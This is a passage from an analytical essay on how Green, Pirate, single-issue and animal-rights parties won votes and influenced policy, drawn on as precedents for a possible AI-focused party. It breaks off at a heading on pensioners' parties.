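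In 2023 the Green economy minister, Robert Habeck, promoted a law to phase out oil and gas heating, which extended the conflict to how people heat their homes. *The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* compares Bavaria and Hesse, which voted soon after the law passed, with Lower Saxony, which had voted a year earlier. In the municipalities that the law affected most, the conservatives gained 6.5 percentage points and the far right 2.4, while the parties in the federal government lost 2.9. Almost everyone can agree on a goal for decades and still divide once a law makes them pay for it. Voters may divide over AI regulation in the same way, though most currently support it in general terms.

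### Two million votes and no seats

The British party began in 1973 as People, the first green party in Europe, and became the Ecology Party two years later. In the 1979 general election it ran just over 50 candidates, which earned it a free election broadcast. Its membership rose from under 1,000 in 1978 to more than 5,000 in 1980. This fits Bischoff's finding that free television time helps new parties.

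In the European election of June 1989 the party, by then called the Green Party, won 14.5% of the United Kingdom's vote, the highest share that any green party had won in a nationwide election. The Christian Science Monitor's *European Parliament Shifts to Left* gave 15%, which is right for Great Britain without Northern Ireland. The Greens won no seats, because Britain elected its members from single-member constituencies and the party's 2.3 million votes were spread too evenly. The Scottish National Party won a seat with 3%, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia.

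Rüdig gives several reasons for the surge. Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister, had warned about climate change in 1988, and the privatisation of the water industry had brought a run of pollution scandals. The Liberals, traditionally the greenest of the established parties, had just merged with the Social Democrats and were struggling to establish a new identity. Thatcher's role doesn't fit easily with Meguid's model, in which a large party that adopts a small party's issue takes votes from it. Her speeches apparently made voters care about the environment before they trusted the Conservatives on it.

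The larger parties then reacted. In 1990 the government published Britain's first white paper covering the whole of environmental policy, and Labour produced its own programme. Meguid attributes the Greens' collapse at the next European election to these policy changes, while Rüdig points to a worsening economy, fading interest in the environment and the Greens' disappointing result in the 1992 general election. These changes all happened within five years, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

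Later Conservatives went further. *From 'greenest government ever' to 'get rid of all the green crap'* (Carter and Clements, 2015) describes how David Cameron used the environment in opposition to modernise his party's image, and how his support helped to build a consensus behind radical change in climate policy. The main law, the Climate Change Act, passed in 2008, two years before the Greens won their first seat in the House of Commons. As the paper's title suggests, Cameron's enthusiasm did not last. Rival parties that adopt a policy because it is popular can stop supporting it when it becomes expensive.

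The British Greens won 2.3 million votes in the 1989 European election but no seats. Britain later adopted proportional representation for European elections, which allowed the Greens to win two seats in 1999 with 7.7% of the vote in London and 7.4% in the South East, about half their share of ten years earlier. The French Greens also faced unfavourable rules, and won no seats in the 1993 parliamentary election despite taking 7% in the first round. An electoral pact with the Socialists helped them enter both the National Assembly and the government in 1997.

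Green parties have had mixed results recently. The German Greens left the federal government after the 2025 election, but in March 2026 they narrowly came first in Baden-Württemberg with about 30% of the vote, and they still hold the premiership there. The British Greens won four seats in the 2024 general election with just under 7% of the vote, and took a fifth seat from Labour at a by-election in Manchester in February 2026. In the Netherlands, GreenLeft, formed in 1990 from several small left-wing parties, now runs jointly with the Dutch Labour Party, and the Greens' separate identity is disappearing. The joint list won 20 of the 150 seats in October 2025, five fewer than in 2023.

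### Whether Green votes changed policy

The German nuclear phase-out is the Greens' best-known achievement. In 2002 the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce. In 2010 a government of conservatives and liberals extended the plants' lives. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the same government shut eight of Germany's seventeen reactors and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, a government that included the Greens kept the last three running until April 2023.

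The German Greens, with 6.7% of the vote, got their main demand into law, lost much of it once their opponents took office, and recovered it because of the Fukushima accident. The Greens were gaining votes at the time, but that may not explain the final decision. In June 2011 Italians also voted in a referendum to block their government's plans for new reactors, even though the Italian Greens had no seats in parliament.

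After Fukushima, public alarm raised the Green vote and also closed reactors, so the two would have moved together even if Green politicians had done nothing. Most research on whether Green parties change policy has this problem. Folke (2009) explains in *Shades of Brown and Green* that, even without such a crisis, voters who care about the environment elect more Greens and also push every other party towards greener policy.

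Comparisons between countries find modest effects and can't fully avoid this problem. Jahn (2021), in *Party families and greenhouse gas emissions*, studied 21 rich democracies between 1990 and 2018. One more Green minister in a cabinet of twenty was associated with a fall of about 77.5 kg per person in yearly greenhouse gas emissions, roughly two and a half years later. The figure for an extra social democrat was only 3.5 kg and was not robust. People in rich countries typically account for around ten tonnes a year, so the Green effect is under 1%. Jahn also chose the time lag that made the model fit best for each country, which tends to make the effect look larger.

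Clegg and Galindo-Gutierrez (2023), in *Green electoral performance and national climate change commitment*, studied government spending on climate in 27 countries from 2001 to 2019. Over a full term, spending was higher by 0.06% to 0.07% of GDP where Greens were in the coalition, an increase of around 8% on the average of about 0.84% of GDP. Seats in parliament without a place in government made no reliable difference. However, Greens were in government in only 38 of the 432 yearly observations, and the paper cites an earlier study of 1970 to 2000 that found no effect of Greens in government on environmental policy.

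Green votes may also affect policy by changing what rival parties do. Clegg and Galindo-Gutierrez found that, among EU members, each extra percentage point of Green vote share was associated with climate spending that was higher by 0.02% to 0.04% of GDP, whether or not the Greens governed. The link was not reliable across all 27 countries. According to Jahn, Neil Carter's 2013 comparison of party positions found a modest response from established parties, strongest among social democrats who had a green party to compete with. Findings from manifestos conflict on how openly rivals compete for Green voters. Clegg and Galindo-Gutierrez cite a 2014 study by Spoon and colleagues, which found that mainstream parties wrote greener manifestos at the election after a Green success. In the 521 manifestos from 1980 to 2011, however, mainstream parties talked less about the environment after Green gains.

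Folke's own method gets much closer to showing cause and effect. In Swedish municipalities, a handful of votes often decides which party gets the last council seat. Folke compared councils where a party had just won an extra seat with councils where it had just missed one, usually by no more than a quarter of a percentage point of the vote. On average the voters should be the same in both, so any difference in policy should come from the seat. An extra five percentage points of seats for the Greens could lead a municipality to start buying renewable energy or running environmental information campaigns. Folke measured policy with a ranking based on surveys, which doesn't show whether pollution fell.

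Baden-Württemberg offers a test on a larger scale. In *Green governments*, Potrafke and Wüthrich (2020) studied the effects of the 2011 state election, which the Fukushima disaster unexpectedly tipped towards the Greens and Social Democrats. In the last poll begun before the disaster, the conservatives and liberals led those two parties by 48% to 43%. The final polls reversed those figures, and a Green became the premier of a German state for the first time. Potrafke and Wüthrich compared the state until 2015 with a "synthetic" Baden-Württemberg, a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same path before 2011. They found no evidence that the Green government had changed economic output, unemployment, carbon dioxide emissions or overall renewable energy use. The share of wind power fell relative to the synthetic state. The clearest effect was that many more children went to comprehensive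 schools.

Four years is a short time for energy policy, and two of the state's four reactors closed in 2011. If coal and gas replaced some of their output, that could have hidden a fall in emissions. The wind result, however, is probably not due to chance. *Wind Power Approval, Decentralization, and NIMBYism* (Lundin, 2023) found that Swedish municipalities approved 38% of wind projects when the Greens were in the ruling coalition and 49% when they were not. Small municipalities accounted for the difference. Lundin doesn't treat the figure as strictly causal, since the Greens may give up wind farms in exchange for a place in the coalition. But both studies suggest that a party can struggle to serve its own cause when its supporters want to protect both the climate and the local woodland.

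Koetter and Popov (2025), in *Green politicians and pollution patterns*, are more positive about the Greens' influence. Over three decades in Germany, local greenhouse gas emissions fell when the party joined a state government, and emissions of air pollutants that harm health fell when it gained influence in a county. Emissions fell mainly because output fell, rather than because energy was used more efficiently. This could mean that the Greens made it harder for polluting firms to operate, or that places losing factories were also gaining people likely to vote Green.

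Based on this research, Greens in office probably get more money and attention for the environment, but the evidence that they cut emissions is weaker.

### What an AI party could and could not copy

The Greens grew out of an existing movement. By the time they ran for parliament, thousands of people had occupied building sites together, and local groups could find candidates and deliver leaflets. Opponents of data centres in the United States have something similar, but most of them want to keep a data centre out of their own town and already vote for one of the two main parties. People who fear an AI catastrophe have campaign groups and researchers but far fewer local branches.

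Opponents of nuclear power could also remove the risk of a local accident by stopping a plant, as they did at Wyhl. Blocking a data centre may spare a town noise and higher electricity bills, but the company can train the same model elsewhere, possibly in another country. *How nuclear power hurts the Greens* combines the locations of German plants with voting records since the 1980s and also finds that the local Green vote tended to fall after a plant opened, probably because the plant brought economic benefits. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so it might win over fewer neighbours, although residents could well come to support it if their town depends on its taxes.

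Accidents helped the Greens less than many people think. The German Greens' vote in Baden-Württemberg doubled from 11.7% in 2006 to 24.2% in 2011, but they already had 21% in the last poll begun before the Fukushima nuclear disaster, partly because of a long fight over rebuilding Stuttgart's railway station. The disaster added about three points, which decided a close election. An AI accident might similarly help a party that already had candidates, money and a reputation on the subject. But the accident would have to be as easy to understand as a nuclear disaster, and people may disagree about whether the AI system, its maker or its user was to blame.

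A new party would also have to compete with the Greens for young graduates, many of whom already vote Green. The Greens also had decades to achieve their goals. German activists ran their first local lists in 1977, the Greens entered the federal government 21 years later, and the country's last nuclear reactor closed in 2023. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years can't wait that long, and would need larger parties to adopt their preferred policy long before a new party was ready to govern.

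## Pirate parties: fast growth and decline

The Pirate parties grew much faster than the Greens, and most shrank just as fast. They are the closest precedent in subject for an AI party, because they campaigned on digital technology and many of their founders worked with it. Rick Falkvinge, a Swedish IT entrepreneur, started the first one in January 2006, and activists in more than 50 countries copied it.

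The Pirate parties' core demand was to legalise the non-commercial sharing of music, films and other files. The entertainment industry called people who did this pirates, and the parties adopted the insult as their name. They also opposed surveillance, because stopping file-sharing requires monitoring what people send one another. They wanted more open government and more direct democracy. Unlike most people who now worry about AI, the Pirates liked the technology they campaigned about and wanted the state to leave it alone.

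| Country | Election | Vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Parliament 2006 | 0.6% | 0 |
| | European Parliament 2009 | 7.1% | 1, then 2 from 2011 |
| | Parliament 2010 | 0.7% | 0 |
| | European Parliament 2014 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Germany | Bundestag 2009 | 2.0% | 0 |
| | Berlin 2011 | 8.9% | 15 |
| | Saarland 2012 | 7.4% | 4 |
| | Schleswig-Holstein 2012 | 8.2% | 6 |
| | North Rhine-Westphalia 2012 | 7.8% | 20 |
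| | Bundestag 2013 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Iceland | Parliament 2013 | 5.1% | 3 |
| | Parliament 2016 | 14.5% | 10 |
| | Parliament 2021 | 8.6% | 6 |
| | Parliament 2024 | 3.0% | 0 |
| Czechia | Parliament 2013 | 2.7% | 0 |
| | Parliament 2017 | 10.8% | 22 |
| | Parliament 2021, with an ally | 15.6% | 4 of the alliance's 37 |
| | Parliament 2025 | 9.0% | 18, two of them Greens |

### Four parties

The Swedish party owed its success to the trial of four men behind The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing website. A Stockholm court sentenced them to a year in prison in April 2009. About 9,000 people joined the party on the day of the verdict, according to ECFR's *Are Pirate Parties relevant to European politics?*, and Cineuropa's *Pirate Party sails to Brussels* reports that membership rose from 14,711 to 36,624. Seven weeks after the verdict, the party won 7.1% of the vote in the European election.

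Sweden's Pirate Party won roughly 226,000 votes in the 2009 European Parliament election, when turnout was only 45.5%. The same number of votes would have been 3.8% of the much larger total in the 2010 parliamentary election, so the party would have just missed Sweden's 4% threshold for entering parliament even if it had kept every vote. It actually won about 38,500 votes in 2010.

Support for the German Pirates surged between federal elections. They entered Berlin's parliament in September 2011 and three more state parliaments the following spring, and one national poll in April 2012 put them at 13%, ahead of the Greens. By the end of that year they were polling at about 4%, and by 2017 they had lost all their state seats. They kept a single seat in the European Parliament for longer because Germany applied no threshold in European elections. Felix Reda won the seat in 2014 with 1.4% of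 the vote, and Patrick Breyer succeeded him in 2019. *German Pirates will not re-enter EU Parliament* reports that the party lost it in 2024 with 0.5%.

Iceland's Pirate Party grew out of anger at the political class after the 2008 banking collapse. Birgitta Jónsdóttir, already a member of parliament for another protest party, formed it with others in November 2012. From spring 2015 the Pirates led the polls for about a year, often with more than 30%. In April 2016 the prime minister resigned after the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, exposed his family's holdings. By the October election the Pirates' support had fallen to 14.5%, which was still their best election result. They lost all their seats in 2024.

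The Czech Pirates came third in 2017. In 2021 they ran joint lists with a centrist party, Mayors and Independents (STAN). Czech voters can mark the candidates they prefer on a list, which may move those candidates up, and the alliance's supporters strongly favoured STAN's. The Pirates therefore got only four of the alliance's 37 seats (Svatoňová, Custodi and Slačálek, *Is there a Pirate Nation, and how populist is it?*, 2026). They joined the government anyway. In autumn 2024 the prime minister dismissed their leader, Ivan Bartoš, over a botched digital system for building permits, and the party left the coalition. Its foreign minister left the party and kept his job. A year later the Pirates won 504,537 votes (ElectionGuide, 2025) and 18 seats, two of which belong to their Green allies (Massachusetts Pirate Party, *Pirates win 18 seats in Czech parliament*, 2025).

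### Protest or conviction

Researchers disagree about whether people voted Pirate because of the party's programme or because they distrusted politicians. The political scientists Gissur Erlingsson and Mikael Persson (2011) studied the Swedish Pirate vote in 2009 and concluded that it was mainly issue voting. Attitudes to internet piracy were an important predictor of voting Pirate, but dissatisfaction with politics was not. *Sailing Along New Cleavages* (2013) also argues that the Swedish Pirates don't fit the usual idea of a populist party.

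Otjes (2019), in *All on the same boat?*, reached a different conclusion from six surveys covering 11 countries and 43,786 respondents. Birth year was by far the strongest predictor of a Pirate vote, followed by political distrust and then views on privacy and state power. In two of the survey series, the least trusting people were more than ten times as likely to vote Pirate as the most trusting.

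The survey questions probably explain some of this ranking. The surveys asked directly about trust in politics or satisfaction with democracy, but only one asked directly about privacy. The others used stand-ins, such as whether the state should spend more on the police, and none of them asked about copyright. In the survey that asked about privacy, the most pro-privacy Germans and Swedes were 30 times as likely to vote Pirate in the 2014 European election as the least pro-privacy, a stronger link than distrust had. For national elections, the same survey showed a stronger link with distrust than with privacy. The surveys also contained few Pirate voters, since Otjes included any country where at least one respondent had chosen the party.

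He also overstates the age effect when he writes that practically no Pirate voters were born before 1985. People born later made up about a fifth of Czech adults in 2017, so more than half of them would have had to vote Pirate to give the party its 10.8% of the vote. Maškarinec (2020) compared more than 6,000 Czech municipalities and found that the party was stronger in places with younger populations, but its support was not confined to 18- to 24-year-olds.

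The Swedish party's base was narrow, though. Cineuropa cites a survey by the public broadcaster in which the party was particularly popular among men under 30. Statistics Sweden's *European Parliament elections 2009, election results* (2009) gives its best result as 37.9%, in Ryd, a district of Linköping that is largely student housing. Its best result in any municipality was 10.2%. The head of the polling firm Sifo told The Local that the party had mainly mobilised people who normally don't vote.

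The Pirates only partly met the three-part test of a cleavage, which requires a shared outlook, a social base and organisation. They had a recognisable outlook, but their social base was unstable because students eventually move out of student housing. They also had very little organisation outside the internet.

### Why most of them shrank

The simplest explanation for the decline, that the Pirates' issue went away, does not fit the timing in Sweden or Germany. Otjes mentions the argument that file-sharing is increasingly a non-issue, and legal streaming services made it easy to hear almost any song for a small monthly fee. But the Swedish party collapsed within fifteen months of its electoral success, while illegal copying was still common. In Germany, the Pirates' concerns were in the news when their vote fell. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence,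 revealed surveillance on a scale that Pirates had long warned about, and three months later the German party won 2.2% of the vote.

The low priority of digital issues in national elections explains more of the Pirate parties' decline. A Swede angry about the Pirate Bay verdict could vote on that alone in a European election, but a national election also decided who would run schools, taxes and hospitals. Iceland's Pirates relied more on political distrust than on digital issues, and by 2024 interest rates and housing had become more pressing to voters.

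Rival parties matter at least as much. *Where have all the Pirates gone?* (2026) compares the parties in Spain, Germany, Poland and Czechia and argues that they grew or declined because of strategic interaction with other parties and movements, rather than a lack of voter demand. Otjes suggests that radical right parties in Sweden and Germany took over the politics of distrust. The dates fit. The Sweden Democrats entered parliament in 2010, in the same election in which the Pirates' support collapsed, and the new Alternative for Germany won 4.7% in 2013. But Otjes didn't track individual voters, and students who wanted less surveillance were unlikely to switch to a party that wanted more police. In Iceland, absorption by neighbouring parties looks much more plausible, since the Social Democrats and a liberal party, Reform, gained heavily in 2024, while the Pirates and the Left-Greens lost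 all their seats.

The Pirates' silence on other subjects hurt them most in Germany. Prospect's *Who are the Pirates?* described a party that still lacked clear views on big issues just as it was becoming successful. Members had argued for years over whether to stick to the core digital issues, as the "Kernis" wanted, or adopt a full programme, as the "Vollis" wanted. The Vollis won some of these arguments, and a party conference endorsed a basic income in December 2011, but voters had little time to connect the party with anything new. Iceland's Pirates had a wider cause, a new constitution, and they lasted eleven years in parliament. A broader programme evidently helps a party but does not guarantee its survival.

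Open participation made the German party's problems worse. Members could debate and propose policy through software called Liquid Feedback, and could vote themselves or delegate their vote on a subject to someone they trusted. The party elected a new executive every year and discouraged strong personalities. These practices attracted members quickly but left nobody with authority to settle quarrels or explain the party's position on the euro crisis.

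Luxembourg helps test this explanation because its Pirates never adopted such methods. Kies and Dumont (2026), in *From Breakthrough to Breakdown?*, describe a centralised party built around two leaders, Sven Clement and Marc Goergen. It won three seats in 2023 and fell into crisis the next summer over financial irregularities and a conflict between the two leaders. Young parties that grow quickly seem prone to damaging quarrels however they make decisions, probably because they have money and seats before they have agreed how to share them.

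Lastly, a base of young men may have been too small and too mobile to hold. In 2019, Otjes thought the Pirates might have come too early and that such parties would have more room once people who grew up online were a larger share of voters. This was a fair prediction, but it has mostly not held up. That share has grown every year since, yet the Icelandic party is out of parliament and the German one is down to half a per cent. Growing up online does not seem to have given people a lasting loyalty to a party about the internet. The Greens also started with young voters, but many of those voters went on to jobs in public services, where they kept meeting people who voted the same way.

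### Why the Czech party is still there

The Czech Pirates are the only one of the four parties that still has seats in parliament, although Iceland's Pirates sat in theirs for longer than the Czech party has so far. The Czech party got in by campaigning mainly on other issues. NDI's *Czech Pirate Party* explains that the party largely sidelined digital issues in its 2017 campaign because it recognised that few voters saw them as a priority, and that it used televised debates to show it had a broader programme. Its main theme was corruption, and it presented the internet as a way to make government transparent.

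The party also had room to grow, because the Czech Greens won only 1.5% in 2017 and young, socially liberal voters in Prague or Brno had no obvious party. Maškarinec found that the Pirates did best in larger towns with low unemployment and high turnout, often in former strongholds of the right. People in these places vote regularly, unlike the Swedish party's occasional voters. The Pirates then gained a lasting opponent in the billionaire Andrej Babiš, prime minister from 2017 to 2021. They won 9% even in 2025, when turnout was the highest since 1998 according to the Czech Statistical Office's *After four years voters changed the composition of the Chamber of Deputies*.

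Being in government nearly undid this. The Czech Pirates moderated their attacks on the establishment to fit into the coalition against Babiš, and some members wanted to return to the party's roots, though they disagreed about what these were. *Pirates the Czech way* (Naxera, Bláha and colleagues, 2026) examines how office pushed the party towards the mainstream. The party then lost its ministries. *A Year of Ups and Downs* (Folvarčný) treats its crises as an opportunity for renewal, and the party chose a new leader, the former Prague mayor Zdeněk Hřib, before the 2025 election.

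The Czech Pirates survived by becoming roughly what a green party is in other countries, and by 2025 their candidate lists included Greens. Copyright reform, which might have drawn someone to the party in 2009, may not have survived the change.

### Two votes out of 754

The Pirates' most famous victory is the defeat of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty that would have strengthened the enforcement of copyright and patents across borders. On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament voted it down by 478 to 39, with 165 abstentions. This was the first time Parliament had used its new power to reject an international trade agreement.

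Pirates held two of the 754 seats, so their votes made no difference to the result. One of them, Amelia Andersdotter, drafted the industry committee's opinion against ACTA, which gave her more influence than a single vote. But four other committees also recommended rejection, and David Martin of the British Labour Party, the member leading Parliament's work on the treaty, had announced his opposition to it in April.

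Street protest seems to have mattered far more than the Pirate parties. Large demonstrations against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement began in Poland in January 2012 and spread across Europe in February, and about 2.8 million people signed a petition. The Polish government suspended ratification within days. Hardly anyone in Poland voted Pirate, so the protests there did not depend on a Pirate party. The German Pirates' surge may have added to the pressure, since other parties could see young voters leaving them that spring, but the same anger probably drove both the marches and the votes. It is similarly hard to separate the effect of Green parties on nuclear power policy from the effect of public opposition to nuclear power.

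Reda influenced policy more directly, though with a weaker result. Parliament put him in charge of its report on how EU copyright law was working, and in July 2015 it adopted an amended, non-binding version by 445 votes to 65. Reda's draft had called for a right to analyse texts and data automatically for any purpose, a question that now matters to companies that train AI models. The adopted text asked only for a proper assessment of such a right, and only for research.

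In March 2019 Parliament passed a copyright directive that Reda had fought for years because he expected it to force platforms to filter what people upload. More than 100,000 people had marched against it the weekend before, mostly in Germany. A motion to allow votes on individual articles failed by five votes, and the directive then passed by 348 to 274. Protest had stopped ACTA seven years earlier, but it failed this time, when the industry was better prepared and the text also contained things that many members wanted. Reda had no clearer success with net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. In October 2015 Parliament rejected the stricter amendments he supported.

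By 2026 the Pirates had one seat in the European Parliament. That July the European Pirate Party (2026) complained that a minority had abused the rules to bring back "Chat Control 1.0", a temporary law that lets companies scan private messages for images of child abuse.

### When the dispute is about jobs

An AI party could probably grow as fast as the Pirates did. In Sweden, a dramatic event, a European election with low turnout and a few thousand volunteers who knew how to use the internet were enough to win the Pirates 7% of the vote. An AI party would then face a national election, in which people also vote on taxes and hospitals, and AI's effect on jobs could help it there.

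Losing access to free music was a small harm, and a cheap subscription solved it. No product will make up for the income someone loses when AI ends their career, so that grievance should last longer than the one over file-sharing. It would also affect people in their forties with mortgages, who vote more reliably than students. An AI party that represented them could attract a broader base than the Pirates, whose supporters were mostly young men.

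An AI party that campaigned on jobs would face stronger rivals than the Pirates did. Hardly anyone in Swedish politics had built a career on file-sharing when Falkvinge started the Pirate Party, but unions and left-wing parties have worked on employment for more than a century. They could take over the issue faster than the Pirates' rivals took over file-sharing. A party focused on extinction risk would face less competition, but like the Pirates, it would campaign on an issue that doesn't affect anyone's pay and could easily lose out to the cost of living.

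Copyright would cause conflict within an AI party. The Pirates wanted it weaker, while illustrators and writers now want it stronger to stop companies from training models on their work. Software engineers who founded an AI party might well share the Pirates' view. Japan's Team Mirai is closer to the Pirates in its enthusiasm for technology than to people who want AI restricted.

For founders who care more about policy than about seats, ACTA is the more encouraging case. Opponents had to defeat one text on a fixed date, and parliament could only approve or reject it. A single vote on an AI treaty or law would give a small party and a large protest a similar chance of defeating it. Most AI rules will probably look more like the 2019 directive, with many articles, years of negotiation and some benefit for nearly everyone.

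## Single-issue parties and the policy they won

Very few parties fit the term "single-issue" for long, though journalists often apply it to Pirate and anti-immigration parties. In 1999 the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde defined a single-issue party by four criteria: its voters have no particular social profile, they support it predominantly because of one issue, it has no ideological programme, and it addresses only one all-encompassing issue. He found that the extreme right parties of Western Europe met none of them. He thought immigration had at best been a catalyst for most of these parties in certain periods, and he expected their wider ideology to keep them going even if immigration stopped being an important issue. Immigration has remained important, so nobody has been able to test that prediction.

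A pensioners' party fails on the first count, because its voters share an age and a source of income. So would a party of people who had lost their jobs to AI. The British Referendum Party came closest to passing. The billionaire James Goldsmith founded it in 1994 to get a vote on Britain's relationship with Europe, and it promised to dissolve after that vote. In the 1997 general election it won 2.6% of the vote and no seats. By then the Conservatives and Labour had both promised to hold a referendum before joining the euro. Britain never joined.

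Single-issue parties that stay in politics soon have to take positions on other issues. Interviewers ask their candidates about taxes and schools, and anyone who wins a seat has to vote on whatever comes before parliament.

### UKIP and the referendum promise

The UK Independence Party (UKIP) was founded in 1993 as a single-issue party to take Britain out of the EU. Nigel Farage, who became leader in 2006, added immigration, selective schools and doubts about climate change to its programme. UKIP became a serious threat in national elections only after it had stopped being a single-issue party. Farage launched the Brexit Party in 2019.

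| Election | Party | UK vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament 1997 | UKIP | 0.3% | 0 |
| European 2004 | UKIP | 16% | 12 |
| Parliament 2010 | UKIP | 3.1% | 0 |
| European 2014 | UKIP | 27% | 24 |
| Parliament 2015 | UKIP | 12.6% | 1 |
| Parliament 2017 | UKIP | 1.8% | 0 |
| European 2019 | Brexit Party | 31% | 29 |
| Parliament 2019 | Brexit Party | 2.0% | 0 |

UKIP never won more than one seat at a general election, but it could take enough votes from the Conservatives to make them lose seats. In December 2012 a survey for Lord Ashcroft, a former Conservative treasurer, suggested that more than one in ten people who had voted Conservative in 2010 would now vote UKIP. Without those votes, the Conservatives would have lost many of their marginal seats. The following month the prime minister, David Cameron, promised a referendum on leaving the EU if he won the next election.

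The Conservatives had been quarrelling over Europe long before UKIP mattered, although the timing makes UKIP look like the cause of Cameron's referendum pledge. William Hague, their leader from 1997, campaigned hard against the euro when UKIP had 0.3% of the vote and was too small to pressure him. In October 2011, 81 Conservative members of parliament defied Cameron by voting for a referendum, and in June 2012, 100 Conservative members signed a letter asking for legislation to prepare one. By most accounts, Cameron had almost decided to promise a referendum by then. The by-elections of November 2012, in which UKIP came second in two safe Labour seats and the Conservatives came fourth and fifth, were too late to explain his decision.

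UKIP still mattered, because many of the rebels were worried about their own seats as well as about Europe. Andrew Cooper, Cameron's pollster, thought UKIP would probably win the 2014 European election and that the resulting panic would force Cameron to promise a referendum anyway. Most likely, the split inside the Conservative Party made a promise probable, and UKIP brought it forward and made it harder to refuse. With no members of parliament, UKIP would have had far less influence over a united government. Hayton (2021) describes the Conservatives as a catch-all party that also had to compete in the centre with the Liberal Democrats and, for a time, New Labour, while Eurosceptic populists challenged it on the right.

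The referendum promise failed to win voters back. Under Meguid's model, copying UKIP should have weakened it, but its vote quadrupled between 2010 and 2015. By then UKIP was campaigning as much on immigration as on Europe, and the promise did not address immigration. The share of voters who thought the Conservatives were the best party to handle immigration fell from 45% in 2010 to under 20% in March 2015. Cooper had warned that concessions would show people that a vote for UKIP wasn't wasted.

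The Conservatives still won a majority in 2015, so Cameron had to hold the referendum he had promised, and 52% voted to leave in June 2016. UKIP then lost most of its voters within a year. When the government missed its own deadline for leaving, Farage's new Brexit Party won the European election of May 2019 and the Conservatives came fifth with 9%. Theresa May, Cameron's successor, had already announced her resignation, mostly because her own MPs had turned against her withdrawal agreement. But the result showed Boris Johnson, who replaced her, how much support another delay might lose the party. Before the December election, Farage withdrew his candidates from all 317 seats the Conservatives had won in 2017. Johnson won easily, and Britain left the EU the next month.

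### Two ways to ban alcohol

American opponents of alcohol, known as drys, tried both a party and a pressure group, so they are the best available comparison. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, never won more than about 2.2% in a presidential election, but it did once affect who became president. In 1884 its candidate, a former Republican governor of Kansas, won about 25,000 votes in New York. The Democrat Grover Cleveland won the state by little more than 1,000 votes, which gave him the presidency. Republicans were furious, but their next platform expressed sympathy with efforts to promote temperance and did not call for a ban.

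The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, never ran candidates of its own. It asked politicians of both parties how they would vote on alcohol and backed those who would vote its way, even if they drank. Protestant churches supplied most of its money and volunteers. In 1905 it opposed Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened a bill that let neighbourhoods vote to close their saloons. Herrick lost to a Democrat who favoured restricting alcohol, although the rest of the Republican state ticket won.

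The League's method makes better use of each supporter than a small party does. Suppose a Republican who opposes a ban leads a dry Democrat by 21,000 votes to 19,000. He loses if 2,001 drys leave him for a Prohibition candidate, but only 1,001 need to switch to the Democrat, because each switch also adds a vote to the Democrat's total. The League could also reward a friendly politician with votes, whereas the Prohibition Party often ran candidates against him.

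The Anti-Saloon League campaigned for prohibition in towns and counties first, then in states, and from 1913 for an amendment to the US Constitution. An amendment needed two-thirds of each house of Congress, which neither party could supply alone. In 1914 the House voted for one by 197 to 190, short of two-thirds. After the League campaigned in the 1916 elections, the House passed one by 282 to 128, with 141 Democrats and 137 Republicans in favour. Three-quarters of the states had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment by January 1919. The Prohibition Party's presidential candidate had won 1.2% of the vote in 1916.

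The League was not solely responsible for Prohibition. Women's temperance groups had been campaigning for decades, and more than twenty states were already dry when Congress voted. The new federal income tax made the government less dependent on taxing alcohol, and the war with Germany turned opinion against brewers with German names. But the even split between the parties in the House is what one would expect if the League's approach had worked. The super PACs that now back candidates of both parties over AI use a similar method, but they rely on large donors instead of congregations.

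Legislators had backed Prohibition, but public support fell once people had lived with the ban and the bootlegging that came with it. The Democrats campaigned for repeal in 1932, and it came by the end of 1933, less than fourteen years after the ban took effect.

### Animals on the agenda

*Imitating the newcomer* (Otjes, 2012) describes how the chair, the director and a policy adviser of a Dutch anti-fur group founded the Party for the Animals in October 2002. The new centre-right cabinet was planning to delay and reverse animal-rights legislation that the activists believed their lobbying had helped to win.

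The party won 0.5% of the vote in 2003, about three-quarters of what it needed for one seat. In 2006 it won two seats, the first that any animal rights party had held in a national parliament. It has held seats ever since, with a peak of six in 2021 and three after the 2025 election. Its best result was 3.8% of the vote, so it would never have entered parliament under Sweden's 4% threshold.

The Party for the Animals had only two of 150 seats, too few to bargain with, but any Dutch member of parliament can ask ministers questions, propose motions and draft bills. In *The Hobbyhorse of the Party for the Animals*, Otjes (2016) found that attention to agriculture and animal welfare rose markedly after the party arrived. He thinks the party very likely caused the rise, because the timing fits and he found no other explanation. Q fever spread from goat farms to thousands of people between 2007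 and 2010, and the epidemic must have accounted for some of the debate about farming, though it began after the party had entered parliament.

The increased attention has led to fewer laws than the party hoped. In June 2011 the lower house passed its bill to ban slaughter without stunning by 116 votes to 30. At least 114 of the votes in favour came from other parties. The senate rejected the bill a year later, after Jewish and Muslim groups objected. In 2021 both houses passed a law containing the party's amendment on how farmers may house animals, but the government postponed it and then proposed a substitute. The country's best-known animal law of the period, a ban on mink farming, came from Socialist and Labour members, and the first version of the bill dates from shortly before the Party for the Animals won its seats.

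The party takes credit for much more. On its website, it claims that the governing parties paid increasing attention to animals, nature and the environment in response to its arrival. The party's *News related to Partij voor de Dieren* lists among its successes a 2024 move in the lower house against cutting off the eyestalks of farmed shrimp, and the scrapping of plans for an airport at Lelystad. The airport had many other opponents, and a later majority can revive such plans. *Party Politics for Animal Advocacy*, a review of animal parties in several countries, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It reports that these parties typically win between 0% and 3% of the vote, that small gains such as a ban on one kind of hunting are common, and that their influence on other parties seems real but is very hard to measure.

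The Party for the Animals also no longer fits Mudde's definition. Surf Wiki describes it as a party founded on animal rights alone that became a left-wing ecological party. Its programme now covers taxes, public transport and refugees. After the 2021 election, its leader attributed its growth to voters who wanted the Earth to stay liveable.

### Pensioners in and out of government

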